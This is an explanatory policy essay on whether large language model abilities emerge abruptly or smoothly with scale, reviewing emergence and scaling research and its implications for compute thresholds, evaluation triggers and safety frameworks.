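# How AI rules and safety frameworks should handle the dispute over whether abilities appear abruptly or smoothly

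## What is the dispute, and why does it matter for rules?

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network unaided. Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds nothing alarming. A few months later it trains a somewhat larger model, using three times as much computation, and has to decide whether to repeat the slow, expensive tests before anyone uses it. If abilities grow smoothly as models grow, the larger model will be a little better than the smaller one, and the old result is still a fair guide. If abilities can appear abruptly, the larger model may do things the smaller one could not do at all. Researchers have argued over this since about 2022. AI laws and company policies depend on the answer, and their writers usually assume one without stating it.

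Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced a version of this decision in August 2025. Its policy at the time called for full testing when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested, which it defined as a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure explained below) or six months of accumulated improvements. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1, an upgrade of Claude Opus 4, met neither condition, so the policy required no new tests. The company ran automated tests anyway. Opus 4 already had stricter safeguards as a precaution, which lowered the stakes. By July 2026 Anthropic had dropped the fourfold figure, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead called for a fresh risk analysis when the company judged a new public model "significantly more capable" than those it had already analyzed. Anthropic still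 compared new models with earlier ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its risk findings by placing the model no higher overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed.

### From computation to risk

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text and adjusting its internal numbers when it predicts badly. Its *training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 53,000 chips running for a week.

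A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that links a model's training error to its size, its data and its compute. In the simplest form,

L = a × C⁻ᵇ

where L is the error (researchers call it the loss), C is compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same factor. With b = 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase cuts what is left by 11% again. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and a developer can extend the line to a model that nobody has built yet.

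*Effective compute* is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a developer uses three times as many operations and also finds a training method three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. This adjustment is inexact. Larsen points out on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site, that the multiplier depends on which test is used to measure the efficiency gain and on how large the models are. Some techniques, such as prompting a model to reason step by step, raise its scores on tasks without changing its prediction error.

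Rules refer to these quantities in several ways. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a check applies; the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Frameworks contain *capability thresholds*, which describe levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set one at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons of mass destruction. An *evaluation trigger* is an event that requires a new round of testing, such as a rise in compute, a date or a release.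 The fourfold rise that Opus 4.1 did not reach was an evaluation trigger.

Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates imperfectly with training error, error with abilities, and abilities with risk. Scaling laws describe the well-established link between compute and error. The dispute is about the link between error and abilities.

### Predictable error, unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to state the policy problem in full. Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, combined points that they acknowledged other researchers had already made separately. A developer can predict how far a model's overall error will fall if it spends more on training, but not which particular abilities the model will gain as a result. The predictable fall in error attracts investment, because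 a company knows roughly what improvement its money will buy, but the company finds out what the model can do only after building it.

Both can be true because any single task is a tiny part of everything a model might write. Performance on one task can change quickly while the average over all text hardly changes. The paper compares this to weather, where a seasonal average is much easier to predict than a particular day.

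Their best-known example is three-digit addition. OpenAI built its 2020 model GPT-3 in several sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the full 175-billion version got 80%. On a broad exam of language understanding, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, close to guessing, and the 280-billion version scored 60%. In a family of Google models, roughly doubling the model's size raised the share of programming problems solved from 6% to 13%, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

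These numbers are weaker evidence of a sudden jump than they first seem. The Gopher comparison spans a more than fortyfold increase in size, and a gradual rise in between would produce the same two scores. The programming example covers a much narrower step, but the gain is only seven percentage points. Ganguli and colleagues said that in their anecdotal experience, jumps happened in a minority of tasks but were not especially rare. They asked for a systematic study of how often jumps occur and whether anything signals them in advance.

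They also demonstrated a different kind of surprise by asking language models to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. Nobody had built the models for this task, and many people think no machine should do it. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an existing risk-scoring program. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly flagged Black defendants even more disproportionately than COMPAS did. Accuracy had increased with model size, but a developer would have discovered the ability only by thinking to test for it. Testing rules have to deal with that problem whether abilities appear abruptly or smoothly.

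The wider argument soon reached legislators. A 2023 paper by Stanford researchers argued that the apparent jumps come from how the tests are scored. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the US House Science Committee then wrote that this work had left the earlier claims "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". That was too strong, because the Stanford paper did not deny that all-or-nothing scores may be the ones that matter in practice, and the 2022 paper it criticized had already warned that such scores can disguise gradual improvement. The question has stayed open since. An early review for governments, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), kept Ganguli and colleagues' distinction between overall progress and specific abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes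 the suddenness as contested.

### Four questions inside one dispute

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "emergent". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, the 2022 paper that popularized it, defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. CSET notes that this definition mentions neither speed nor surprise, although the paper's argument relies on both. Someone who calls an ability emergent may therefore mean only that larger models have it and smaller ones don't, or also that it appeared suddenly or unexpectedly, and a rule-maker needs to know which.

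Most of the published evidence concerns model scale. Researchers train a family of models that differ in size or compute, give them all the same test, and check whether the score rises gradually or stays flat and then jumps. In one example that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes from the emergence literature, accuracy on a modular arithmetic task begins to climb suddenly after about 10²² operations of training. How narrow a jump must be to count as abrupt is a judgment call. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) describes models that consistently fail a task that a model five or ten times larger does well. For a rule, the important factor is the difference in scale between one test and the next. A developer that tests at each fourfold increase would test at least once before reaching a model ten times larger, and might detect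 the ability while it is only partly developed.

An ability can also appear suddenly partway through the training of a single model. Researchers have seen this on algorithmic tasks and call it grokking, as Ganguli and colleagues mention in a footnote. Such jumps matter for deciding whether a developer should test saved copies of a model during training and how the model should be protected during that time. They do not imply that finished models of increasing size would show a jump on the same task.

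Outsiders, including regulators, see the released models but rarely the intermediate ones. Even if an ability improves smoothly with scale, they will see a jump if the developer scales up a lot between releases. Bengio and colleagues also report that gains increasingly come from work after the initial training, such as refining a model for specific tasks or letting it use more computation when it answers. A new release can therefore be much more capable than the last one with nearly the same training compute, and in that case whether abilities appear smoothly or abruptly with scale explains little of the improvement.

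The shape of the curve does not settle whether anyone can forecast an ability. Suppose a developer gives a 200-question test to three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, and they answer 2, 4 and 8 questions correctly. The score seems to double at each step, so after three more steps it should reach 64. But if the middle model had answered one more question correctly, the scores would be 2, 5 and 8, which looks like a steady gain of three per step and leads to 17. One lucky guess could therefore change the forecast from 32% to 8.5%, even though both curves are smooth.

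An abrupt change can still be predictable. Water in a kettle goes from still to boiling within moments, but anyone with a thermometer and a watch can say in advance when it will happen. To predict a jump in an AI ability the same way, forecasters need a measure that rises steadily before the jump, as the water's temperature does. For three-digit addition, models' accuracy on individual digits improved smoothly, and researchers could calculate the jump from it. But they devised that measure after seeing the jump, and CSET doubts that it will be easy to find one beforehand for something as complicated as planning a biological attack.

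### Where the answer enters a rule

A rule for advanced AI has to specify whom it covers, when they must test, and when their safeguards must be ready. The dispute affects each decision differently.

Legislators often use a compute threshold to decide which models a rule covers, partly because developers can estimate training compute before training begins. If abilities grow smoothly with compute, models just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike. The threshold is then somewhat arbitrary, but a misplaced one does limited harm, and a regulator can move it as evidence comes in. If abilities jump, models on either side of the jump differ greatly, and a threshold set slightly too high misses the models it was meant to cover. Someone who expects jumps and doubts that anyone can forecast them will want the threshold well below the largest model that has proved harmless, and will accept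 that it covers many harmless models too. A jump at a known point would be the easiest case, since legislators could set the threshold there and exempt every model below it.

Heim and Koessler would make the dispute matter less by using compute only to pick out models for closer study and basing most decisions about safeguards on the results. Others doubt that compute picks out the right models under either view. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against relying on compute alone, because training methods improve quickly and developers are shifting computation from training to use. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* similarly argues that more compute reliably meant stronger abilities when the initial training run made up 90 to 99% of total compute, but that the relationship has weakened as developers rely more on other methods.

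The timing of tests depends most directly on whether abilities appear smoothly or abruptly. If they appear smoothly, a test that finds no dangerous ability limits how dangerous a slightly larger model can be, so the developer can increase compute by some factor before testing again. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. At that pace, counting raw compute alone, a developer would reach a fourfold trigger once a year and a twofold trigger, which Larsen quotes from an OpenAI policy, twice a year. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes an October 2024 admission that some of its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer its earlier policy described. The company judged the risk minimal because, at that point, "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale".

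If abilities appear abruptly, the interval between tests is dangerous. Larsen notes that within a single fourfold step, a model might gain strong abilities that the smaller model did not show at all. A developer who takes this seriously will test every new model before using it, and probably also test copies saved during training. That costs more, and if abilities appear smoothly, most of the extra tests will find nothing new. Abrupt gains between releases call for a different testing trigger, tied to the calendar or to the release itself, because improvements made after the initial training may never set off a trigger based on compute.

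The *lead time* is how long a developer needs to put safeguards in place after a warning. A framework can provide that warning by setting an *alert threshold*, a test result below the capability threshold. The distance between the two is the *safety margin*. Suppose the capability threshold is a score of 50% on some test, the alert threshold is 30%, and scores rise by 10 points every six months. The developer then has a year between the two thresholds, which is enough if its safeguards take nine months to build. But if the score goes from 5% to 60% between two tests, it passes both thresholds at once and the developer gets no advance warning. The developer then needs to have the safeguards already or delay the model until they are ready.

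Even if abilities appear smoothly, the margin has to allow for the *elicitation gap*, the difference between what a model does in a test and what a skilled user could later get it to do. For instance, step-by-step prompting made existing models much better at mathematics with no further training.

Being able to forecast an ability could matter more than whether it appears abruptly or gradually. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) envisions researchers knowing the level of training error at which a class of abilities tends to appear. A developer with that knowledge could prepare for an abrupt ability as easily as for a gradual one. Without it, the developer would still have some warning of a gradual ability once it began to rise, provided that somebody was measuring it.

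People who want early precaution tend to stress sudden jumps, while those who would rather wait for evidence tend to prefer the smooth view, because gradual change leaves time to act after the first signs. Bengio and colleagues call the choice an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting can leave society exposed. But the abrupt view does not automatically favor early rules. If nobody can predict which ability will appear next, it is hard to know which safeguard to build, and a legislature that guesses wrong may be stuck with the wrong rules for years.

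## Do abilities appear abruptly or smoothly?

### The original evidence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues took test scores that other researchers had published for several families of language models and plotted them against training compute. They called an ability emergent if scores stayed at the level of guessing as compute increased, then rose well above that level. They argued that nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the earlier scores.

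Many of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few solved examples and the model answers a new problem without further training. Others added a technique, such as having the model write out its reasoning. The amount of compute at which scores rose above chance varied enormously across the paper's cases.

| Task | Model family | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
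| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the working | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Math word problems, with written reasoning | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
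| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that the architecture was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance because it was larger, with no major change of architecture. Scale can also turn a harmful technique into a helpful one. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, made models worse if they were trained with 7 × 10²¹ operations or fewer but improved them at 10²³, so a developer who tried it only on small models would have dropped it.

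But these curves had few points. The two PaLM models on either side of the Word in Context jump differ almost ninefold in compute, so the rise between them may have been gradual, as with Gopher. The position of a jump also depended on the model family. LaMDA, another Google model, needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to do the same arithmetic test, and Wei and colleagues expected that better training data could produce an ability at a smaller scale. A compute figure such as 10²³ therefore applies to certain models of that period and doesn't measure the difficulty of the task.

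### The objection about scoring

For six of the tasks that seemed to jump, Wei and colleagues also measured the models' prediction error on the correct answers. That error was already falling in small models whose test scores had not moved. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford developed this into a full explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argue that the models improve smoothly and that the researcher's choice of score creates the jump.

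A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose its chance p of getting any one token right rises gradually with scale, as a scaling law would suggest. An exact-match score gives a point only when the whole answer is right. If the answer has L tokens, and an error on one token makes an error on the next no more likely, then

exact-match score ≈ pᴸ

For an answer of 30 tokens, this gives:

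| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 0.90 | 4% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 0.3 |

When accuracy on single tokens rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the exact-match score rises by seventy percentage points. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily over the same range. A short test makes the jump look even more abrupt, because a model that gets 0.1% of answers right will usually score zero on 200 questions and seem unable to do the task.

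The formula is only approximate because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, errors on neighboring tokens are not independent. They tested its predictions on the four sizes of GPT-3 then publicly available, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, scores on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of token changes, additions or deletions needed to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance under exact match. Scores also fell with answer length at roughly the predicted rate.

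Schaeffer and colleagues could not run new tests on most other model families, so they examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Researchers had labeled emergent abilities there by hand, and the labels clustered under four of the 39 preferred scoring methods. Exact match and a multiple-choice grade, which gives a point when the model ranks the right option first, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the correct answer. They also created an apparent jump in a small image-reconstruction network. The network improved smoothly with size, but it seemed to gain an ability suddenly when they counted only the images it reproduced to within a fixed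 tolerance.

The arithmetic experiment is the most convincing part because it holds the outputs fixed and changes only the scoring. The 92% figure is weaker evidence because a popular scoring method will turn up more often in any list of results. The figure has to be compared with how much of BIG-Bench uses those two methods.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a combined score for easy and hard questions can also show a threshold even when progress within each group is smoother. Under the paper's stricter standard, a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump remains when researchers change the scoring method, the group of questions and the prompt, and if they can identify a mechanism behind it.

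### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists did not think the Stanford work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most direct experimental reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, which plots test scores against training error instead of compute or size. Training error is a better measure of how much a model has learned than parameter count, because a small model trained on a lot of text may have learned as much as a large model trained on little.

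The team, from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. It saved and tested a copy of each of the three main models about every 43 billion tokens, so its curves have many more points than those from 2022. Models with the same training error got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two sets of math word problems), models stayed at chance level until their training error fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

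Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on the exam questions with two continuous scores, the probability that the model assigned to the right answer and the Brier score. The turning point remained under both.

Du and colleagues also examined the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing about the subject averages a Brier score of 1.5 if it always puts all its confidence in one option, and 0.75 if it spreads its confidence evenly. Lower is better, so a model can halve its score just by becoming less confident, without learning a single answer. Du and colleagues saw the Brier score improve before the turning point, but until then it was no better than 0.75. A smooth Brier curve is therefore poor evidence that an ability was growing all along.

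However, Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve rather than a vertical jump, with scores climbing gradually once the error falls below 2.2. A developer who tested often enough would see the climb begin, but couldn't have predicted when from the earlier flat stretch. The 2.2 figure applies only to this collection of text and this way of dividing it into tokens, so it can't be carried over to another company's models. Du and colleagues also caution that larger models may not have any further turning points.

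### When all-or-nothing is the right score

Another reply is to accept the Stanford arithmetic but dispute what follows from it. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number does not arrive, even if the other digits are right. Suppose a cyberattack has ten stages and every one must work. If a model's success rate per stage goes from 80% to 90% to 97%, its chance of completing the attack goes from 11% to 35% to 74%. The steep curve for the whole attack measures the danger to the network's owners. The smooth curve for each stage is still useful to them because it rises earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues leave room for this view when they write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences.

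But few real attacks require a model to get everything right in one unaided attempt. If attempts are easy to repeat and failures are obvious, a model that succeeds 4% of the time reaches even odds after about 17 independent tries. A skilled person working with the model might also repair the one stage it got wrong. In both cases, the danger appears earlier and more gradually than an exact-match score suggests. All-or-nothing scoring fits best where a single failure ends the attempt or alerts the defender. The right score therefore depends on the threat, and an evaluator may need both.

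### Many small jumps under one smooth curve

Abrupt and smooth change can coexist if they happen at different levels. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces called quanta. A piece might be a fact or a simple procedure, and a network has either learned it or not. Some pieces are useful far more often than others, and networks learn those first.

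The model assumes that the usefulness of the pieces follows a power law: the k-th piece helps on a share of the text proportional to k⁻⁽ᵅ⁺¹⁾, where α is a positive constant. Once a network has learned the first n pieces, its remaining avoidable error comes from all the pieces it still lacks. Adding up their shares gives

avoidable error ∝ n⁻ᵅ

If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the network, which produces the smooth scaling law that developers observe. With α = 0.4, the hundredth piece is useful only about 1/630 as often as the first, so learning it could take a narrow ability from absent to complete while barely changing the average error.

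Michaud and colleagues first tried this on artificial data. They created 500 puzzles, each of which required telling whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones, and made some puzzles appear far more often than others. As they enlarged the networks or the training set, each puzzle went from unlearned to learned around a particular scale, while the average error fell smoothly. Because they built this structure into the data, the experiment shows only that the mechanism can produce a scaling law.

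Their evidence from real language is more mixed. They measured the error of Pythia models, a public family from the nonprofit EleutherAI, on about 10 million tokens of text. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The error on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these tokens draws on many pieces at once, as a person's height depends on many genes. This pattern fits their theory, but ordinary gradual learning would also produce it.

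Later work partly supports the model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that it predicts well how error falls with network size but usually underestimates how quickly error falls during training. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's error by groups of similar examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

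If the theory is roughly right, a broad ability that draws a little on many skills should improve gradually, and a narrow one may improve abruptly. The difficult case is an ability that needs all its component skills at once. It could stay out of reach until the model learned the last skill, even if the model had been acquiring the others for a long time.

### Chance differences between training runs

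Training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. Most published scaling curves use one training run at each model size, so they can't separate the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times to find out how much luck matters.

In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of models that had learned to handle the longer sums and one of models that had not. The share of runs that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size. In a second task, counting, some seeds produced a sudden jump as the models grew and others a nearly straight line, with the same data and settings.

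A skill can seem to appear abruptly even when the chance of learning it rises steadily with model size. Suppose that chance is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. If a developer trains one model of each size, there is a 32% chance that only the large model learns the skill, and another 32% chance that only the medium and large models do. The results therefore show a single jump from failure to success nearly two-thirds of the time.

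These findings don't fully support either side of the original dispute. Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous error measure, and the two clusters remained, so the scoring objection does not explain them. But the size at which a single run jumps depends partly on chance. They did find one real threshold, since no model with fewer than three layers, or fewer than two attention heads per layer, learned the longer sums. Successful runs appeared as soon as models passed this minimum, but models had to be well above it before most runs succeeded.

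Training a large language model many times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers reset part of an existing one. They scrambled the last attention layer and the output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, then retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored near 0%. At 10% the models split into two clusters, and above 20% all of them scored at least roughly the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reached that level consistently with only 10% exam questions.

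A score near 0% on a four-option test means a model is failing to give a valid answer at all. Much of what these models learned or failed to learn was therefore how to answer in a multiple-choice format. This might also explain part of the bend that Du and colleagues found on exam questions. But their models improved from the start on a reading test with a similar format, and the same bend appeared on math problems that were not multiple choice.

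Luck may also matter less in ordinary training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes how van der Wal and colleagues compared training runs with different random seeds. Abilities generally appeared at similar stages, although some runs differed substantially. The two findings are compatible if luck is decisive mainly for skills near the limit of what a model of a given size can learn. A developer who trains a single large model has no direct way to tell whether a particular skill is one of these.

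### Sudden changes inside a model

If jumps are real, something inside the model should change when they happen. In the best-known example, described by Barez and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues tracked the formation of "induction heads" in language models. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens a model draws on when it predicts the next one, and induction heads are attention heads that let the model continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of it. They formed in a narrow window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt improved sharply in the same window, while the overall training error showed only a small bump.

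In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for abrupt changes in ability in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size and copies saved throughout training. In one task, the prompt contained a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. Every run at 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very small and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The timing of this rise depended on the seed, and larger models learned the task earlier on average.

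To test the cause, they compared the first copy that had the ability with the copy saved just before it. They recorded which earlier tokens each attention head in the later copy drew on, then forced the same pattern onto the earlier copy and changed nothing else. Doing this for 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier copy could already do the rest of the task and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. They found similar results on three other simple tasks, including identifying which of two people in a sentence received something.

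Experiments on artificial data suggest why this step is abrupt. Models trained on longer sequences went longer without progress before they found the relevant positions. On one task, once the sequence was long enough, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased attention toward the correct positions, the models learned the task almost immediately.

This is good evidence for a mechanism, and the probability of the right token is a continuous measure, so the 2023 objection does not apply in its original form. But probability can also hide early progress, because a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is invisible on an ordinary graph. The jumps also occurred during training, not between finished models of increasing size. Baherwani and colleagues measured each jump on a single prompt and found that different examples of the same task jumped at different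 times, so a score averaged over many examples would rise more gradually. The patching experiment needed the later copy to supply the attention patterns, so it could not have revealed an ability that no copy yet had.

The models all had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the tasks were elementary. Baherwani and colleagues call it an open question whether the findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) has a similar limitation. It reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same time. One badly chosen score can't easily explain a simultaneous shift, but a change in vocabulary is very different from a dangerous ability.

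### Reinforcement learning and larger models

The studies so far concern training on text. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward when its answer passes a check. There is reason to expect jumps in this kind of training, because until the model solves a hard problem at least occasionally, it gets almost no reward to learn from.

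*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes this pattern in two models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. On tasks that included writing code to simulate bouncing balls, the models received little reward for a long time, then improved suddenly. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account for a simplified setting with problems of several lengths. When the next length is much harder than the last, the model succeeds only rarely and by luck, so it learns very little from those successes. Training on the shorter problems keeps improving the model's internal features even after its scores on them stop rising. Once the model can make progress on the longer problems, it learns to solve them in a few rounds.

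Abilities do not always appear in jumps during reinforcement learning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) sorts training problems by how models learn them. It finds that models improve smoothly on some hard problems but never improve on others, even though they keep earning rewards on those problems. A long flat stretch in performance may therefore or may not lead to a jump, and it looks much the same in either case.

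Even a model with 14 billion parameters is small by commercial standards. The largest model in this argument is PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and the evidence from it consists of published scores at a few model sizes. The experiments that can distinguish between explanations use many seeds or intervene inside the model, and they were done on much smaller models. Zhao and colleagues call repeated training at large scale prohibitively expensive, so this gap is unlikely to close soon.

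### What each side concedes and what remains disputed

Wei and colleagues, who started the dispute, were more cautious than the slogans that followed and never claimed that all abilities appear abruptly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them as saying that many abilities "arise smoothly", that some get worse with scale, and that others never rise above chance. However, they thought exact-match scoring did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks.

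On the other side, Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues are more cautious. They write that some previously claimed abilities appear to be mirages, but that nothing in the paper should be taken to mean language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also allow that some abilities could arrive abruptly while others only seem to.

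The two sides therefore agree that some famous jumps, above all in arithmetic, were largely a result of how the tests were scored. They also agree that some narrow skills do appear suddenly during training, including on continuous measures, and that average error falls smoothly in either case.

Most dangerous abilities fall between these extremes, and researchers still disagree about them. Planning an attack or finding a flaw in software takes many skills. Such an ability should grow gradually if a model can make up for a missing skill with others, but it could appear quickly if every skill is essential and the model gains the last one. Experiments on repeating a string of numbers can't show which of these is closer to the truth. Researchers also haven't settled how common jumps are after correcting for scoring, small test sets and luck.

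It is also an open question whether the smooth measure beneath a jump can help predict the jump. A December 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, *Emergent abilities and grokking*, observed that nobody knew how to predict where a jump would occur. Nearly three years later, Barez and colleagues found that almost all the evidence for early-warning signs inside models was still retrospective, meaning that researchers already knew when the ability had appeared and then searched the model's saved copies for a sign of it.

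## Can the arrival of a dangerous ability be forecast?

Rule-makers need to know when a dangerous ability will arrive more than they need to know whether it will arrive abruptly or smoothly. Researchers have tried several forecasting methods, mostly on exam questions and programming problems, where anyone can check the results. The methods differ in the inputs they need, how far ahead researchers have tested them, and how large their errors were.

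### Extending a curve from smaller models

OpenAI made the best-known forecast before it finished training GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. It trained much smaller models in the same way, had each one attempt Python programming problems many times, and worked out the share of attempts that succeeded. It then fitted a formula with the same form as a scaling law:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C⁻ᵏ

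Here C is training compute, and α and k are constants. Extending the curve from models that had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute closely predicted GPT-4's pass rate.

This worked because the small models could already solve the problems occasionally. If a model never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero, the logarithm is undefined, and there is no curve to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) describe the same limit. They say researchers can predict quite accurately how stronger models will do once some models do better than guessing, but they knew of no established method for predicting this when every existing model is guessing.

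When a model scores zero only because it had too few attempts, more attempts can help. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries will succeed about ten times in 100,000. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) uses such heavy sampling, and its forecast for a model with 2.4 billion parameters on a code-writing test was off by only 0.05%. But the study did not include models of 10 billion parameters or more, and on tasks that showed emergence, it only fitted a curve to existing results. The method also needs a computer to grade the answers, because no laboratory could pay biologists to read 100,000 answers about growing a virus.

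Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites work by Owen on the BIG-Bench collection of tasks. When Owen extrapolated performance to ten times more compute, the average error was about 6 percentage points for a combined score and about 18 points for an individual task. A regulator worried about one ability has to work with the larger error.

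Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast for another reason, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues identified in 2024. The probability a model gives to the right answer improves fairly predictably with scale, but the score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the right answer from 20% to 30%, but raises one wrong answer from 15% to 35%. It now gets the question wrong. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), each step from raw probabilities to a final score weakens the link with scale.

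In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalyzed existing data on how task performance scales and found predictable improvement in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experimental setup could also completely change the shape of the scaling curve. OpenAI's forecasting success with GPT-4 is therefore a poor guide to how well forecasts will work on tasks that were not chosen for forecasting.

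### Combining many public models

A developer usually publishes only three to five models in a family, too few to determine the shape of a scaling curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead combined 77 public models from 21 families. The researchers compared the models by their scores on eight standard tests rather than by compute, because some families get more ability than others from the same amount of compute. They then looked for a few underlying factors behind the scores. A single factor, roughly a measure of general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. Within each family, the general factor rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

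They then used the three factors to predict scores on harder tasks:

log(p / (1 − p)) = weighted sum of the three factors + a constant

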